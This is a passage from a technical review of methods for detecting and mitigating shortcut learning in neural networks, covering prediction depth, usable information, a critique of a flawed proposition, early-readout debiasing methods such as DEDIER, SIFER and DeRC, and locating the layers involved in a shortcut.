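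Fast detection does not strengthen the evidence for a shortcut, because easy images would also settle early if the network were using a core feature, and their peak could be just as stable.

### Usable information

Murali and colleagues try to explain their results with usable information, a concept from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) that measures how much a restricted class of models can learn about the label from the input. Encrypting a message does not change its Shannon information, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it can make the message useless to someone with limited computing power. Similarly, an image may contain everything needed to identify its label, but in a form that a particular kind of network cannot learn to use.

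To calculate usable information, one finds the model in the class that best predicts the label without seeing the input, and the model that best predicts it from the input. Each model's error is its average cross-entropy, measured in bits:

usable information = error without the input − error with the input

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended this to single examples. If *g*(*y*) is the probability that the first model assigns to the correct label *y*, and *g*′(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the second assigns to it after seeing the input *x*, then

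pointwise usable information = log₂ *g*′(*y* | *x*) − log₂ *g*(*y*)

With two equally common classes, *g*(*y*) is 0.5. If the second model gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.9, the image has 0.85 bits of pointwise usable information. If the probability is only 0.2, the value is −1.32 bits, because seeing the image made the prediction worse. The usable information of the dataset is the average over all examples.

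The measure can point to shortcuts on its own if the models receive only part of each input. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that just 50 potentially offensive words contained most of the information that BERT could use to predict the label in a hate speech detection dataset. It can show that such words are available as a shortcut, but someone has to choose which words to test.

Murali and colleagues compared pairs of datasets with and without a spurious feature. The two datasets in each pair had the same mix of labels, so the difference in usable information equals the difference in the second model's error.

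| Dataset | Mean prediction depth | Error with the input |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, all pneumothorax patients with drains | 53.43 | 0.1171 |
| NIH, all pneumothorax patients without drains | 75.33 | 0.2321 |
| KMNIST with patch | 1.06 | 0.0024 |
| KMNIST without patch | 5.25 | 0.0585 |

In both pairs, the dataset with the spurious feature had a lower mean depth and more usable information. But for KMNIST, the patch added only about 0.06 bits of usable information to what the network could already learn from the characters. The label carries 3.32 bits in total, since the ten classes are equally common. The network still relied almost entirely on the patch. The amount of usable information does not explain this shortcut well, because the characters provided nearly as much. How quickly or in how few layers the network could extract the information seems to matter more.

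On KMNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, images with greater prediction depth had less usable information on average, as expected of two measures of difficulty.

### Whether Proposition 1 follows from its assumptions

Proposition 1 is meant to connect the two measures. Informally, it states that if a dataset with a spurious feature has a sufficiently lower mean prediction depth than the same kind of dataset without it, then the first dataset has more information that a convolutional network can use. The proof considers a network with *N* layers and two cut-off layers, *L* and *K*, where *L* is no later than *K*. It makes four assumptions:

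1. The network is well trained, so the part after any layer is as good at predicting the label as any model of its kind.
2. The layers after *K* can compute anything that a 29-neighbour probe can, and such a probe can do anything that a linear classifier can.
3. From each layer to the next, the information that a nearest-neighbour probe can use grows by at least *τ* and at most *ε*.
4. All but a share *ψ* of the images with the spurious feature have a depth of at most *L*, and all but a share *ψ* of those without it have a depth greater than *K*. The share *ψ* is less than one half, and *L* must also satisfy an inequality.

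The proof first sets a minimum for the usable information in the dataset with the spurious feature. Most of its images are settled by layer *L*, where each is supposed to have at least some amount *δ* of pointwise usable information. The layers from *L* to *K* then add at least *τ* each:

information with the spurious feature ≥ (1 − *ψ*)*δ* + (*K* − *L*)*τ*

For the other dataset, the proof sets a maximum. Most of these images are not settled at layer *K* and should have less than *δ* there. The remaining share *ψ* can have at most *M* bits each, where *M* is the information in the rarest label, and each layer after *K* adds at most *ε*:

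information without the spurious feature ≤ (1 − *ψ*)*δ* + *ψM* + (*N* − *K*)*ε*

The conclusion follows only if the minimum is at least as large as the maximum. After cancelling the terms in *δ* and dividing by *τ*, this requires

*L* ≤ *K* − (*N* − *K*)*ε*/*τ* − *ψM*/*τ*

But the inequality in the fourth assumption is

*L* < *K* + (*N* − *K*)*ε*/*τ* − *ψM*

The middle term has the wrong sign and the last term lacks a division by *τ*, so the assumption is much too weak. For example, a network with 14 layers and two equally common classes has *M* = 1 bit. If *K* = 12, *ψ* = 0.1, *τ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.1, the stated inequality only requires *L* to be below 15.9, which is true of every layer. The proof requires *L* to be at most 6. If *L* were 12, the minimum usable information for the first dataset would be 0.3 bits below the maximum for the second, so either dataset could have more.

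Correcting the inequality makes the assumption very demanding. In this example, 90% of the images with the spurious feature would have to settle by layer 6, and 90% of those without it after layer 12. Since *ε* cannot be smaller than *τ*, the cut-off *K* must lie at or beyond the middle of the network, so more than half of the images without the spurious feature must settle in the second half of the network. KMNIST images without the patch probably do not meet this condition, since their mean prediction depth in VGG16 was only 5.25.

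The proof has other gaps that correcting the inequality would not fix. To obtain the minimum, it assumes that pointwise usable information is never negative for images with a depth greater than *L*. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it can be negative for an individual example. A few images with very negative values could bring the average below the supposed minimum.

The maximum depends on another doubtful inference, that if an image's depth is greater than *K*, the probe at layer *K* disagrees with the final prediction. That probe may agree and a later one disagree, as in the earlier clothing example, so an image can have a lot of usable information at layer *K* even though its depth is greater. The third assumption may fail too, because intermediate probes can be more accurate than later ones, and then the information does not grow at every layer.

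Proposition 1 is therefore not proved as stated. The measurements do not rely on it, but without it the method has no theoretical guarantee. Even a correct version would only compare how much information a class of models can get from two datasets. It would not show which features a particular network uses.

### Monitoring mutual information instead

*Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed tracking the mutual information between the input and the network's learned representation, which measures how much one could learn about the input from the representation. This monitor does not use layers. A network that relies on a white patch can discard almost everything else in the image, so the mutual information should fall when the network starts using the shortcut.

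Mutual information is very hard to compute for images and ordinary networks, so Adnan and colleagues studied an infinite collection of infinitely wide networks, whose training follows the neural tangent kernel. The collection's outputs have a known distribution, so they could calculate an upper bound on the mutual information at each step of training.

They first trained networks on MNIST digits labelled odd or even, with a white patch in the corner of every even digit. The bound rose at the start of training and then fell sharply. The loss on digits without patches began to rise at about the point where the bound began to fall, which suggests that the networks had started to use the patch. A map of the pixels that most affected the prediction also highlighted the patch.

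The sharp fall largely disappeared in another test, where the shortcut was imperfect because only some of the even digits had a patch. When 80% of them had one, the rule "a patch means even" would still be right for about 90% of all digits if both classes were equally common. In such cases the bound ended lower than with a weaker shortcut, but it no longer fell much during training. Most real shortcuts are imperfect, so the sharp fall, which is the clearest warning sign, may be missing in practice.

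Adnan and colleagues also trained networks to tell men from women on CelebA portraits chosen so that all the men had black hair and all the women had blonde hair. The bound levelled off at a lower value than it did without this correlation, though they measured it on only 100 training images.

They say this method has an advantage over heatmaps, which they consider ineffective for this purpose, because it needs no domain knowledge. However, unless the bound falls sharply, one needs a training run without the shortcut to know what value to expect. Prediction depth has a similar problem, but it works on ordinary networks and shows which images had predictions that settled in early layers, so a person can look at them.

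### When depth misses a shortcut or raises a false alarm

Easy tasks also produce low prediction depths when the network solves them as intended. MNIST digits had a mean depth of 2.2 without any planted shortcut, and Baldock and colleagues treated lower depths on simpler tasks as a basic check of the measure. An early peak is therefore suspicious only if there is good reason to think the task is hard for the network. How hard people find the task is an imperfect guide, because a disease that slightly changes the texture of the whole lung might be hard for a radiologist to recognise but easy for an early layer to detect.

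Reference tasks give only a rough range. Murali and colleagues expected KMNIST to fall between MNIST and CIFAR-10 in difficulty, and those two datasets had mean prediction depths of 2.2 and 6.8. The patch's depth of 1.06 was clearly below this range. But in the Dominoes experiment, networks trained on KMNIST characters with MNIST digits above them relied completely on the digits. Their mean prediction depth would probably have been close to 2.2, at the edge of the range, and might not have raised suspicion.

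When a shortcut is nearly as hard as the core feature, there is no clear gap between their prediction depths. The method may also miss shortcuts that are simple to a person but need several layers. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports an experiment with planted shortcuts in CheXpert X-rays, using the confidence of probes instead of prediction depth. Noise spread over the whole image made the probes overconfident in the earliest layers, but shortcuts confined to a small area caused strong overconfidence only in later layers.

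Rare shortcuts are also hard to see in a plot of the whole dataset. The 100 CIFAR-10 images in which Mulchandani and Kim planted a line would barely show, even if they all had the same low prediction depth.

A peak may also remain after the network stops relying on the spurious feature, since networks often retain such features, as Qiu and colleagues found. If an early layer still encodes the background, its probe can correctly label every image whose background matches its label. These images have a low prediction depth even if the final prediction comes from the animal's shape.

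Whether relying on a shortcut causes errors depends on the data the network is applied to. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model in which the same learned tendency towards a shortcut causes failure on some new data but not on others. Measuring prediction depth on the training set cannot distinguish these outcomes.

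### Thresholds and error rates

Murali and colleagues do not say how large or how early a peak must be to count as a detection, and they give no false-alarm rate. Their plots from the second epoch all come from datasets with shortcuts, so we cannot tell from them how often a peak appears that early in a clean dataset of similar difficulty. The original KMNIST and the balanced NICO++ dataset are useful controls, but two clean datasets are too few to estimate an error rate.

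Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, replaced the visual judgement with a statistical comparison. As Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) describe it in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, the method trains one network on data without shortcuts and another on data in which a planted shortcut, such as a small red square, perfectly predicts one class. Both networks then classify the same test images, with the shortcut present in half the images of each class. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, checks whether the networks' mean prediction depths differ.

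A significance test controls the chance of declaring a difference in depth when there is none, but it does not give the chance of wrongly reporting a shortcut. With thousands of images, very small differences become statistically significant. If each network classified 5,000 images and the depths had a standard deviation of 4 layers, a difference of 0.16 layers would be significant at the 5% level. Two networks trained on the same clean data could differ by that much because they started from different random weights. Comparing many pairs of clean networks would give a more useful threshold.

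Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the test always requires a dataset without shortcuts as a reference. Boland and colleagues tried it only on shortcuts they had planted. A hospital that suspects a shortcut in its own X-rays may find it harder to produce a clean reference than to run the test. Repeated training runs could help set an error rate. The experiment in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) has a suitable design, because it trains many networks with different random seeds on digits with a planted shortcut and records nine quantities during training, including loss and prediction entropy.

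*Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025) reports error rates for a method that does not use prediction depth. The method calculates a score after training and compares it with a fixed threshold of 0.15. It detected 79% of the planted shortcuts and raised no false alarms on datasets without them. When one class in a dataset had a shortcut, however, it correctly cleared only 83% of the other classes. Users can judge from these rates how much to trust the method's warnings, which they cannot do from the depth plots. The rates apply to planted shortcuts in time series, though, and cannot be transferred to prediction depth.

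## Finding examples that contradict a shortcut by predicting labels from early layers

Prediction depth measures how early a network settles on an answer, but not whether that answer is correct. An early readout is a label prediction made by a small classifier attached to an early layer of the network being trained, and it can be compared with the correct label. If the layer mainly encodes the background, the readout should confidently label a waterbird on land "landbird". Its confident errors would therefore identify examples that contradict the shortcut.

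Tiwari and colleagues use this signal in DEDIER, short for debiased distillation with early readouts. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger, already trained teacher network. Small students tend to rely on spurious features more than their teachers do, so DEDIER makes the student match the teacher more closely on the images that the student's early readout gets wrong.

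Every image starts with a weight of 1. The procedure allows any interval between updates, but Tiwari and colleagues repeated these steps after every epoch:

1. Train the readout on the labels for one epoch, with the representation at the chosen layer as its input.
2. Compare the readout's prediction for every training image with the image's label.
3. Give each misclassified image a larger weight for the next epoch, depending on how confident the readout was.

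The weights therefore change as the student learns, whereas JTT takes its error list from a separate network and keeps it fixed.

### What the readouts got wrong after one epoch

To test the signal, Tiwari and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for one epoch on Waterbirds and on CelebA and fitted a linear readout at each layer. On Waterbirds, the readouts at early layers misclassified almost 100% of the minority images. The final-layer readout misclassified far fewer of them, even after only one epoch. The pattern was the same on CelebA.

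Precision, the share of misclassified images that belong to the minority, was only about 10% to 20%. What this means in images depends on the definition of "minority", because Tiwari and colleagues use the term for any group that conflicts with the shortcut and also for the group with the worst accuracy. With a recall of 100%, the Waterbirds training set gives these counts:

| Meaning of "minority" | Minority images | Images the readout gets wrong | False alarms |
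|---|---|---|---|
| Both conflicting groups | 240 | 1,200 to 2,400 | 960 to 2,160 |
| Waterbirds on land only | 56 | 280 to 560 | 224 to 504 |

"Minority" more plausibly means only the 56 waterbirds on land than all 240 images that conflict with the shortcut. Under the broader meaning, the readout would be wrong on 25% to 50% of the training set, while a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be wrong on only 23%. Under the narrower one, many of the false alarms may be landbirds on water, which also conflict with the shortcut. Even a readout that followed the background exactly, and so misclassified all 240 conflicting images, would have a precision of only 23% for waterbirds on land, so a precision of 10% to 20% is better than it sounds.

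The high recall, however, is weaker evidence than it seems, because a readout that answered "landbird" for every image would also misclassify all 56 waterbirds on land, along with the 1,057 waterbirds on water. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 without pre-training, trained on a version of Waterbirds with smaller birds, first classified every image as a landbird and only later began to classify by background. Errors recorded during that first stage identify the rarer class, regardless of background.

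Confidence helps to separate the two kinds of error. Tiwari and colleagues measure it by the confidence margin:

confidence margin = highest class probability − second-highest class probability

With two classes, a readout that gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95 has a margin of 0.9. The readouts' errors had a larger average margin on minority images than on other images, and the difference was greatest at the early layers. In a later summary, *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024) calls confident errors "a fairly strong, automated indicator" of dependence on potentially spurious features. The averages support this for groups of images, but they don't show how often a single confident error marks an image that contradicts the shortcut.

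### From margins to weights

An image that the readout classifies correctly keeps a weight of 1. For a misclassified image,

weight = exp(*β* · margin^*α*)

The parameter *β* sets the largest possible weight, and *α* controls how much the weight depends on the margin. With *β* = 4, the maximum is *e*⁴, or about 55. The table compares *α* = 0.05, the value selected for Waterbirds, with *α* = 0.5, the largest value tried.

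| Probabilities of the wrong and right label | Margin | Weight with *α* = 0.05 | Weight with *α* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 35.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9 | 53.5 | 44.5 |

With *α* = 0.5, the confident error counts about 12.5 times as much as the hesitant one. With *α* = 0.05, it counts only 1.5 times as much, and even an error with a margin of 0.01 has a weight of 24. The setting chosen for Waterbirds therefore gives all errors nearly the same large weight and makes little use of the confidence that was supposed to improve the precision.

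For example, if the readout misclassified 200 conflicting images with a margin of 0.9 and 400 other images with a margin of 0.1, the conflicting images would have 37% of the total weight with *α* = 0.05 and 61% with *α* = 0.5. But the choice of *α* hardly affected the results on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 90.3% with *α* = 0.05 and 89.5% with *α* = 0.5, and it stayed between 88.9% and 90.8% across eight combinations of *α* and *β*.

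Tiwari and colleagues also report the mean weight of each group. Their table swaps the names "landbird" and "waterbird", so the names below are based on the counts in *Mind the GAP*.

| Waterbirds group | Images | Mean weight | Share of images | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 3.2 | 73% | 35% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 39.1 | 4% | 22% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49.0 | 1% | 8% |
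| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 10.6 | 22% | 35% |

The weighting raised the conflicting images' share from 5% to about 31% without using group labels in its formula. But waterbirds on water had more than three times the mean weight of landbirds on land, even though the background agrees with the label in both groups, so the readout's errors partly reflect which class is rarer.

This problem is worse on CelebA, where most of the extra weight went to images with the rare hair colour rather than to those that contradict the shortcut, as with JTT's error list. Blonde men, the rare conflicting group, had the largest mean weight (19.5), but they are so few that their share of the total weight only rose from 0.9% to about 6%. The share of blonde women, who agree with the shortcut, rose from 14% to about 41%. Non-blonde women formally conflict with the shortcut but had a mean weight of only 2.0.

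### What the weights add to distillation

The student models were a ResNet-18 for images and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, for text. Besides Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, Tiwari and colleagues used CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with the label "toxic". The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
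|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary training on labels | 33.8% | 44.1% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
| Student, distillation with equal weights | 84.9% | 84.4% | 74.0% | 51.0% |
| Student, DeTT | 87.5% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 77.9% |
| Student, DEDIER | 89.8% | 89.6% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| Teacher | 91.4% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 77.7% |

Most of the improvement on Waterbirds comes from the teacher. Distillation with equal weights raised worst-group accuracy by 51 points, and the early readouts added another 4.9. The early readouts also added 5.2 points on CelebA and 4.3 on CivilComments. The 28-point gain on MultiNLI is harder to interpret, because average accuracy was only 50.7% for the student trained on labels and 57.3% for equal-weight distillation. BERT normally gets about 84% on this task, so the baselines may have been poorly trained.

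DeTT, an earlier method, gives more weight to examples that a separate network, stopped early in training, misclassifies, and copies the teacher's last layer into the student. DEDIER outperformed DeTT by 2.3 points on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CivilComments, but the 0.1-point difference on CelebA is much smaller than the variation between runs.

Moving the readout tests the claim about early layers more directly. On Waterbirds, the student's worst-group accuracy tended to fall as the readout moved deeper, and a readout from any of the ResNet's first three stages gave better results than one from the fourth and last. Tuning selected the earliest position on three datasets and the second-earliest on MultiNLI.

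An error in the early readout does not show that the finished network relies on the shortcut. During distillation on Waterbirds, the early readout misclassified the conflicting groups until the end of training, though with less confidence, but the groups' error rates at the final layer converged. The later layers had learned to recognise these birds even though the early layer did not provide enough information to do so.

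DEDIER also needs more group labels than its weighting formula alone would require. Training the teacher with Group DRO required them for the whole training set. Tiwari and colleagues also needed them for the validation set, where they used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training and to choose *α*, *β*, the readout's position, the learning rate and the weight decay from a grid of 720 combinations. An early readout can flag examples without knowledge of the shortcut, but these experiments do not show how well it works when nobody knows the shortcut well enough to label groups for tuning.

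*Out of Spuriousity* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2024) lists DEDIER among the methods that need group labels for validation. Its own method, PruSC, doesn't need group labels. PruSC clusters the representations in the last hidden layer of a fully trained network and uses the clusters to extract a smaller network that relies less on the spurious feature. It reached 89.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, about the same as DEDIER, but only 82.5% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, its eight clusters separated men from women with 97.3% purity, slightly better than they separated the hair colours, so gender, the spurious feature, was still easy to find in the last hidden layer after training.

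Methods that improve results on Waterbirds and CelebA may not help on harder datasets. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) compared debiasing methods on frozen representations from CLIP, a large vision-language model. On UrbanCars, which has two spurious features, most methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a linear classifier with no debiasing. This is only indirect evidence about DEDIER, which trains the whole student.

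### Erasing what an early readout can predict

DEDIER cannot flag conflicting examples if the training set contains none. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) introduces SIFER, which avoids this limitation by acting on features instead of examples. SIFER attaches a small network to an intermediate layer and trains it to predict the label. This training does not change the main network, so the small network can only use features that the main network already computes.

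Every 30 to 70 batches, depending on the dataset, SIFER freezes the readout and changes the layers below it until the readout can no longer tell the classes apart. It does this by minimising a forgetting loss. With *n* classes and readout probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

forgetting loss = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

For two classes, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 1.52, while equal probabilities give the minimum of 0.69. Ordinary training then resumes, and the network must learn to predict the label another way. Moving or enlarging the readout changes which features it can detect and SIFER can erase.

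Tiwari and Shenoy warn that a simple feature may be the best one for the task. The readout doesn't show whether it is, so how much SIFER erases depends on the validation data. They tested this with two artificial datasets in which an easy and a hard feature both predicted the label perfectly. One contained red 0s and green 1s, and the other paired digits with vehicles, as Shah and colleagues had done. They tuned SIFER twice for each dataset, once with validation data in which only the hard feature was informative and once with data in which only the easy one was.

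| Dataset | Informative feature in the validation data | Test accuracy from the hard feature | Test accuracy from the easy feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Digit (hard) | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits | Colour (easy) | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Digit and vehicle | Vehicle (hard) | 62.4% | 48.9% |
| Digit and vehicle | Digit (easy) | 47.2% | 99.8% |

On the coloured digits, the same method produced a network that relied on either shape or colour, depending on the validation data. The early readout therefore identified an easy-to-use feature, and the validation data determined whether the method treated it as spurious.

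Erasing a shortcut also does not guarantee that the network learns the core feature. In the vehicle experiment, SIFER removed the reliance on digits, but accuracy from the vehicle alone was only 62.4%, compared with 58.1% after ordinary training. The vehicle became easier to decode from the later layers with linear probes, but the network's own predictions improved little.

SIFER worked better on natural images. In BAR, a set of photographs of six activities, the training backgrounds always match the activity. For example, the climbers are on rock in the training images and on ice in the test images. With validation images taken from the training set, SIFER raised accuracy from 35.3% to 65.8%. The best earlier method reached 64.4%, a difference within the variation between SIFER's runs. When Tiwari and Shenoy instead used a fifth of the test images for validation, SIFER reached 72.1% and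 ordinary training 51.9%. Validating on test images is useful but not essential. The 65.8% result is good evidence that erasing early features can help even if no training example contradicts the shortcut.

With SIFER, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 40.0% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ImageNet networks tend to get wrong. On CelebA, accuracy on the conflicting images rose from 52.5% to 88.0%, while gender became harder to predict from the later layers and hair colour became easier to predict. Tiwari and Shenoy tuned SIFER on CelebA by its average accuracy over the groups, which requires a group label for every validation image, although they say they used no knowledge of which attributes were spurious.

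Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) start from nearly the opposite assumption in *OccamNets*, that networks should prefer simple solutions. They argue that a network relying on a digit's colour, texture and background together follows a more complicated rule than one relying on its shape alone. An OccamNet can make a prediction at several layers, called exits, and a gate at each exit estimates how likely that prediction is to be correct. The network stops at the first exit where the estimate is at least 0.5 and outputs that exit's prediction.

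In training, OccamNets treat early errors much as DEDIER does. An exit weights each example by 1.1 minus the previous gate's estimate that the example is already solved, so weights range from 0.1 for examples that look solved to 1.1 for those that look unsolved. But OccamNets also use the early exits for final predictions, except for the first, which Shrestha and colleagues deliberately train to favour easy examples and then discard. OccamNets matched or beat existing methods on biased image datasets, which is evidence against treating every correct answer from an early layer as a shortcut. However, they also restrict how much of the image each exit uses, so the result does not isolate the effect of exiting early.

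### Early readouts in text classifiers

Researchers have used early readouts on text to find examples that agree with a shortcut. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) attach a small classifier to the third of BERT's twelve layers, because the early layers mainly encode words and syntax, and train it together with the main model. If this classifier gives the correct label a probability *p* above 0.8, the example's weight in the main model's training falls to 1 − *p*. For example, a sentence pair with *p* = 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while one with *p* = 0.75 keeps its full weight.

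The readout gives each word an attention score, which determines how much the word contributes to the readout's prediction. During training, Ghaddar and colleagues also add random noise to each word's representation in proportion to this score, so that the later layers cannot depend too heavily on the same words.

On HANS, where word overlap is misleading, accuracy rose from 62.4% with ordinary BERT to 71.2%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI data fell from 84.5% to 83.2%. The weights alone raised HANS accuracy to 68.6%, compared with 62.8% for the noise alone, so most of the benefit came from identifying which examples to count less.

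The readout can become too accurate to single out examples with shortcuts. To prevent this, Ghaddar and colleagues reduce an example's weight in the readout's training while the main model still gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, so the readout learns from the easy examples first. Without this restriction, the share of MultiNLI training pairs that the readout confidently got right rose from 18% to 23%, and the main model's accuracy on HANS fell to 64.6%. In one pair, the first sentence said that a man's knees were bothering him and the second that he was in tip-top condition. The unrestricted readout gave the correct label, contradiction, a probability of 0.77, and the restricted one gave it 0. Recognising that contradiction requires some understanding of the sentences, so a correct prediction from early layers does not always come from a shortcut.

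Ghaddar and colleagues tuned the readout's layer and the two thresholds on the shifted test sets, including HANS. They acknowledge that this assumes some knowledge of the test data, and to limit the problem they used the same settings for three tasks. Several other settings worked about as well, as long as the readout was on layer 3 or 4.

In *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) first checked what different layers of BERT had learned. They used Quora Question Pairs (QQP), where the task is to recognise duplicate questions and word overlap is a spurious feature. A pair agreed with the shortcut if more than 70% of the words overlapped and the questions were duplicates, or if less than 30% overlapped and they were not. Pairs in the same overlap ranges but with the opposite labels conflicted with it.

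Readouts at all layers did well on the agreeing pairs and worse on the conflicting ones. Readouts from the first five layers were only slightly less accurate than later ones on agreeing pairs, but much less accurate on conflicting pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that early and late layers both encode the spurious features, and that early layers encode fewer of the core features. If they are right, an early readout identifies conflicting examples mainly because it lacks the information needed to classify them correctly.

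Their method, DeRC, adds the representation *h*₄ from layer 4 to the representation *h*₁₂ from the last layer during training, and removes it afterwards:

prediction during training = softmax(*W*(*h*₄ + *h*₁₂) + *b*)

prediction after training = softmax(*Wh*₁₂ + *b*)

A separate readout trains layer 4 to predict the label. Since *h*₄ already supplies the easy features, the last layer can reduce the loss more by encoding features that *h*₄ lacks. The error of the final prediction does not pass back through the added connection, so it cannot improve *h*₄ for the main task.

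Wang and colleagues also tried DePoE, a variant that uses the layer-4 readout's probabilities to identify examples that agree with the shortcut and reduce their influence. Comparing DePoE with the original method shows how useful the readout is for selecting examples. PAWS is a test set of question pairs in which word overlap is misleading.

| Method | MultiNLI, ordinary data | HANS | QQP, ordinary data | PAWS |
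|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 84.5% | 62.3% | 91.0% | 33.5% |
| Ghaddar and colleagues | 83.2% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 46.5% |
| DePoE | 83.6% | 62.6% | 79.7% | 59.2% |
| DeRC | 82.8% | 72.6% | 88.4% | 59.8% |

DePoE hardly improved accuracy on HANS, and it improved accuracy on PAWS but lost 11 points on ordinary questions. The readout's predictions, at least in this form, were therefore a poor guide to which examples to give less weight. Ghaddar and colleagues got much better results on HANS using a neighbouring layer, but they restricted what the readout could learn and tuned the method on HANS. DeRC does not require identifying which examples agree with the shortcut, which may explain why it better balances accuracy on ordinary and shifted data.

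DeRC also discards some useful information, because layer 4 encodes core features too. Adding *h*₄ back after training slightly improved accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on conflicting examples. Wang and colleagues chose layer 4 partly based on their analysis of word overlap, so they used knowledge of one shortcut, though they didn't use group labels in training. DeRC worked well with any layer from 1 to 7, though slightly worse with the first two.

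Later work supports the finding that spurious features are not confined to early layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that early layers contribute to shortcuts mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and late layers mostly by losing the core feature. In *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifying sounds from a few examples, changing the background noise reduced accuracy at the first stage of the network and reduced it more at the final representation.

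Intermediate layers can also contain features worth keeping. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) fitted classifiers to different layers using a few labelled examples from the shifted data. Across six datasets, the best intermediate layer generally gave higher accuracy on the shifted data than the last layer. Erasing everything a readout can predict from an intermediate layer could therefore remove features the network needs when the shortcut fails.

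## Locating the layers involved in a shortcut

Erasing a shortcut or retraining only part of a network requires knowing which layers to change. Some researchers look for the first layer where a probe can detect the shortcut. Others measure how much each layer's weights contribute to errors on data where the shortcut fails. The two methods can give very different answers. For example, a probe can detect the shortcut in an early layer even when the last layer's weights contribute most to the errors.

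### Comparing distributions of prediction depth

A comparison of mean prediction depths can show that a shortcut makes predictions settle earlier, but not at which layers. To find those layers, Boland and colleagues combined prediction depth with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *P*(*l*) be the share of test images with a depth of *l* in a network trained with a shortcut, and *Q*(*l*) the share in a network trained without it. Then

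KL divergence of *P* from *Q* = sum over layers of *P*(*l*) · log₂(*P*(*l*) / *Q*(*l*))

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The table gives an invented example with four layers.

| Layer | Share with the shortcut, *P* | Share without it, *Q* | Term in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | +1.16 |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 30% | −0.12 |
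| 4 | 10% | 40% | −0.20 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.84 bits |

The large positive term for layer 1 shows that the additional images settle there. The divergence can also reveal a change that leaves the mean depth the same. For example, if a quarter of the images settle at each of four layers in the clean network, while half settle at layer 1 and half at layer 4 in the other network, both networks have a mean depth of 2.5, but the divergence is 1 bit.

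It has two weaknesses for this purpose. It ignores the order of the layers, so a shift of one layer can count as much as a shift of ten. It is also infinite if the shortcut network settles some images at a layer where the clean network settles none, which could easily happen at the earliest layers. Adding a small number to every count avoids this, but the result then depends on the number added.

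Dombrowski and colleagues report that the planted shortcuts included small red squares and semi-opaque curved lines. Boland and colleagues isolated the layers involved for several shortcuts, architectures and datasets. They found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlated with the depth at which its features appeared and with how much the network relied on it. This fits the idea that networks favour features they can compute in a few layers, although nobody has shown that the same correlation holds for naturally occurring shortcuts.

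### How confident the probes are at each layer

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh measured the confidence of linear probes instead of prediction depth. If a probe gives a disease the probability *p*, then

confidence = |*p* − 0.5|

The probe's confidence is summed over a batch of images. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 both give a confidence of 0.4, so the measure doesn't show which class the probe favours or whether its prediction is right.

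They trained pairs of ResNet-18s to detect pneumothorax in 2,914 CheXpert X-rays, half of them from patients with the condition. They trained one network in each pair on the original images and the other on images with a planted shortcut that perfectly indicated the disease. The shortcut was either random noise over the whole image or a small square in a fixed or random place. After training, they fitted a probe at each intermediate layer and compared the two networks on the same held-out images.

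Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh think the noise raised confidence at earlier layers than the squares did because it consists of low-level features that need hardly any processing. They saw similar patterns in other architectures and in photographs of skin lesions.

The design of the probe may explain part of the difference. Each probe averages every feature over the whole image before classification. Noise affects features across the whole image, so it changes these averages, but a feature that responds only to a square covering 1% of the image averages just 1% of its local strength. Nearest-neighbour probes that keep the positions can detect a small mark in much earlier layers. In the experiment by Murali and colleagues with Japanese characters, such probes could detect the white patch after a single layer. The layer at which a localised shortcut seems to appear therefore depends on the probe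 as well as the network.

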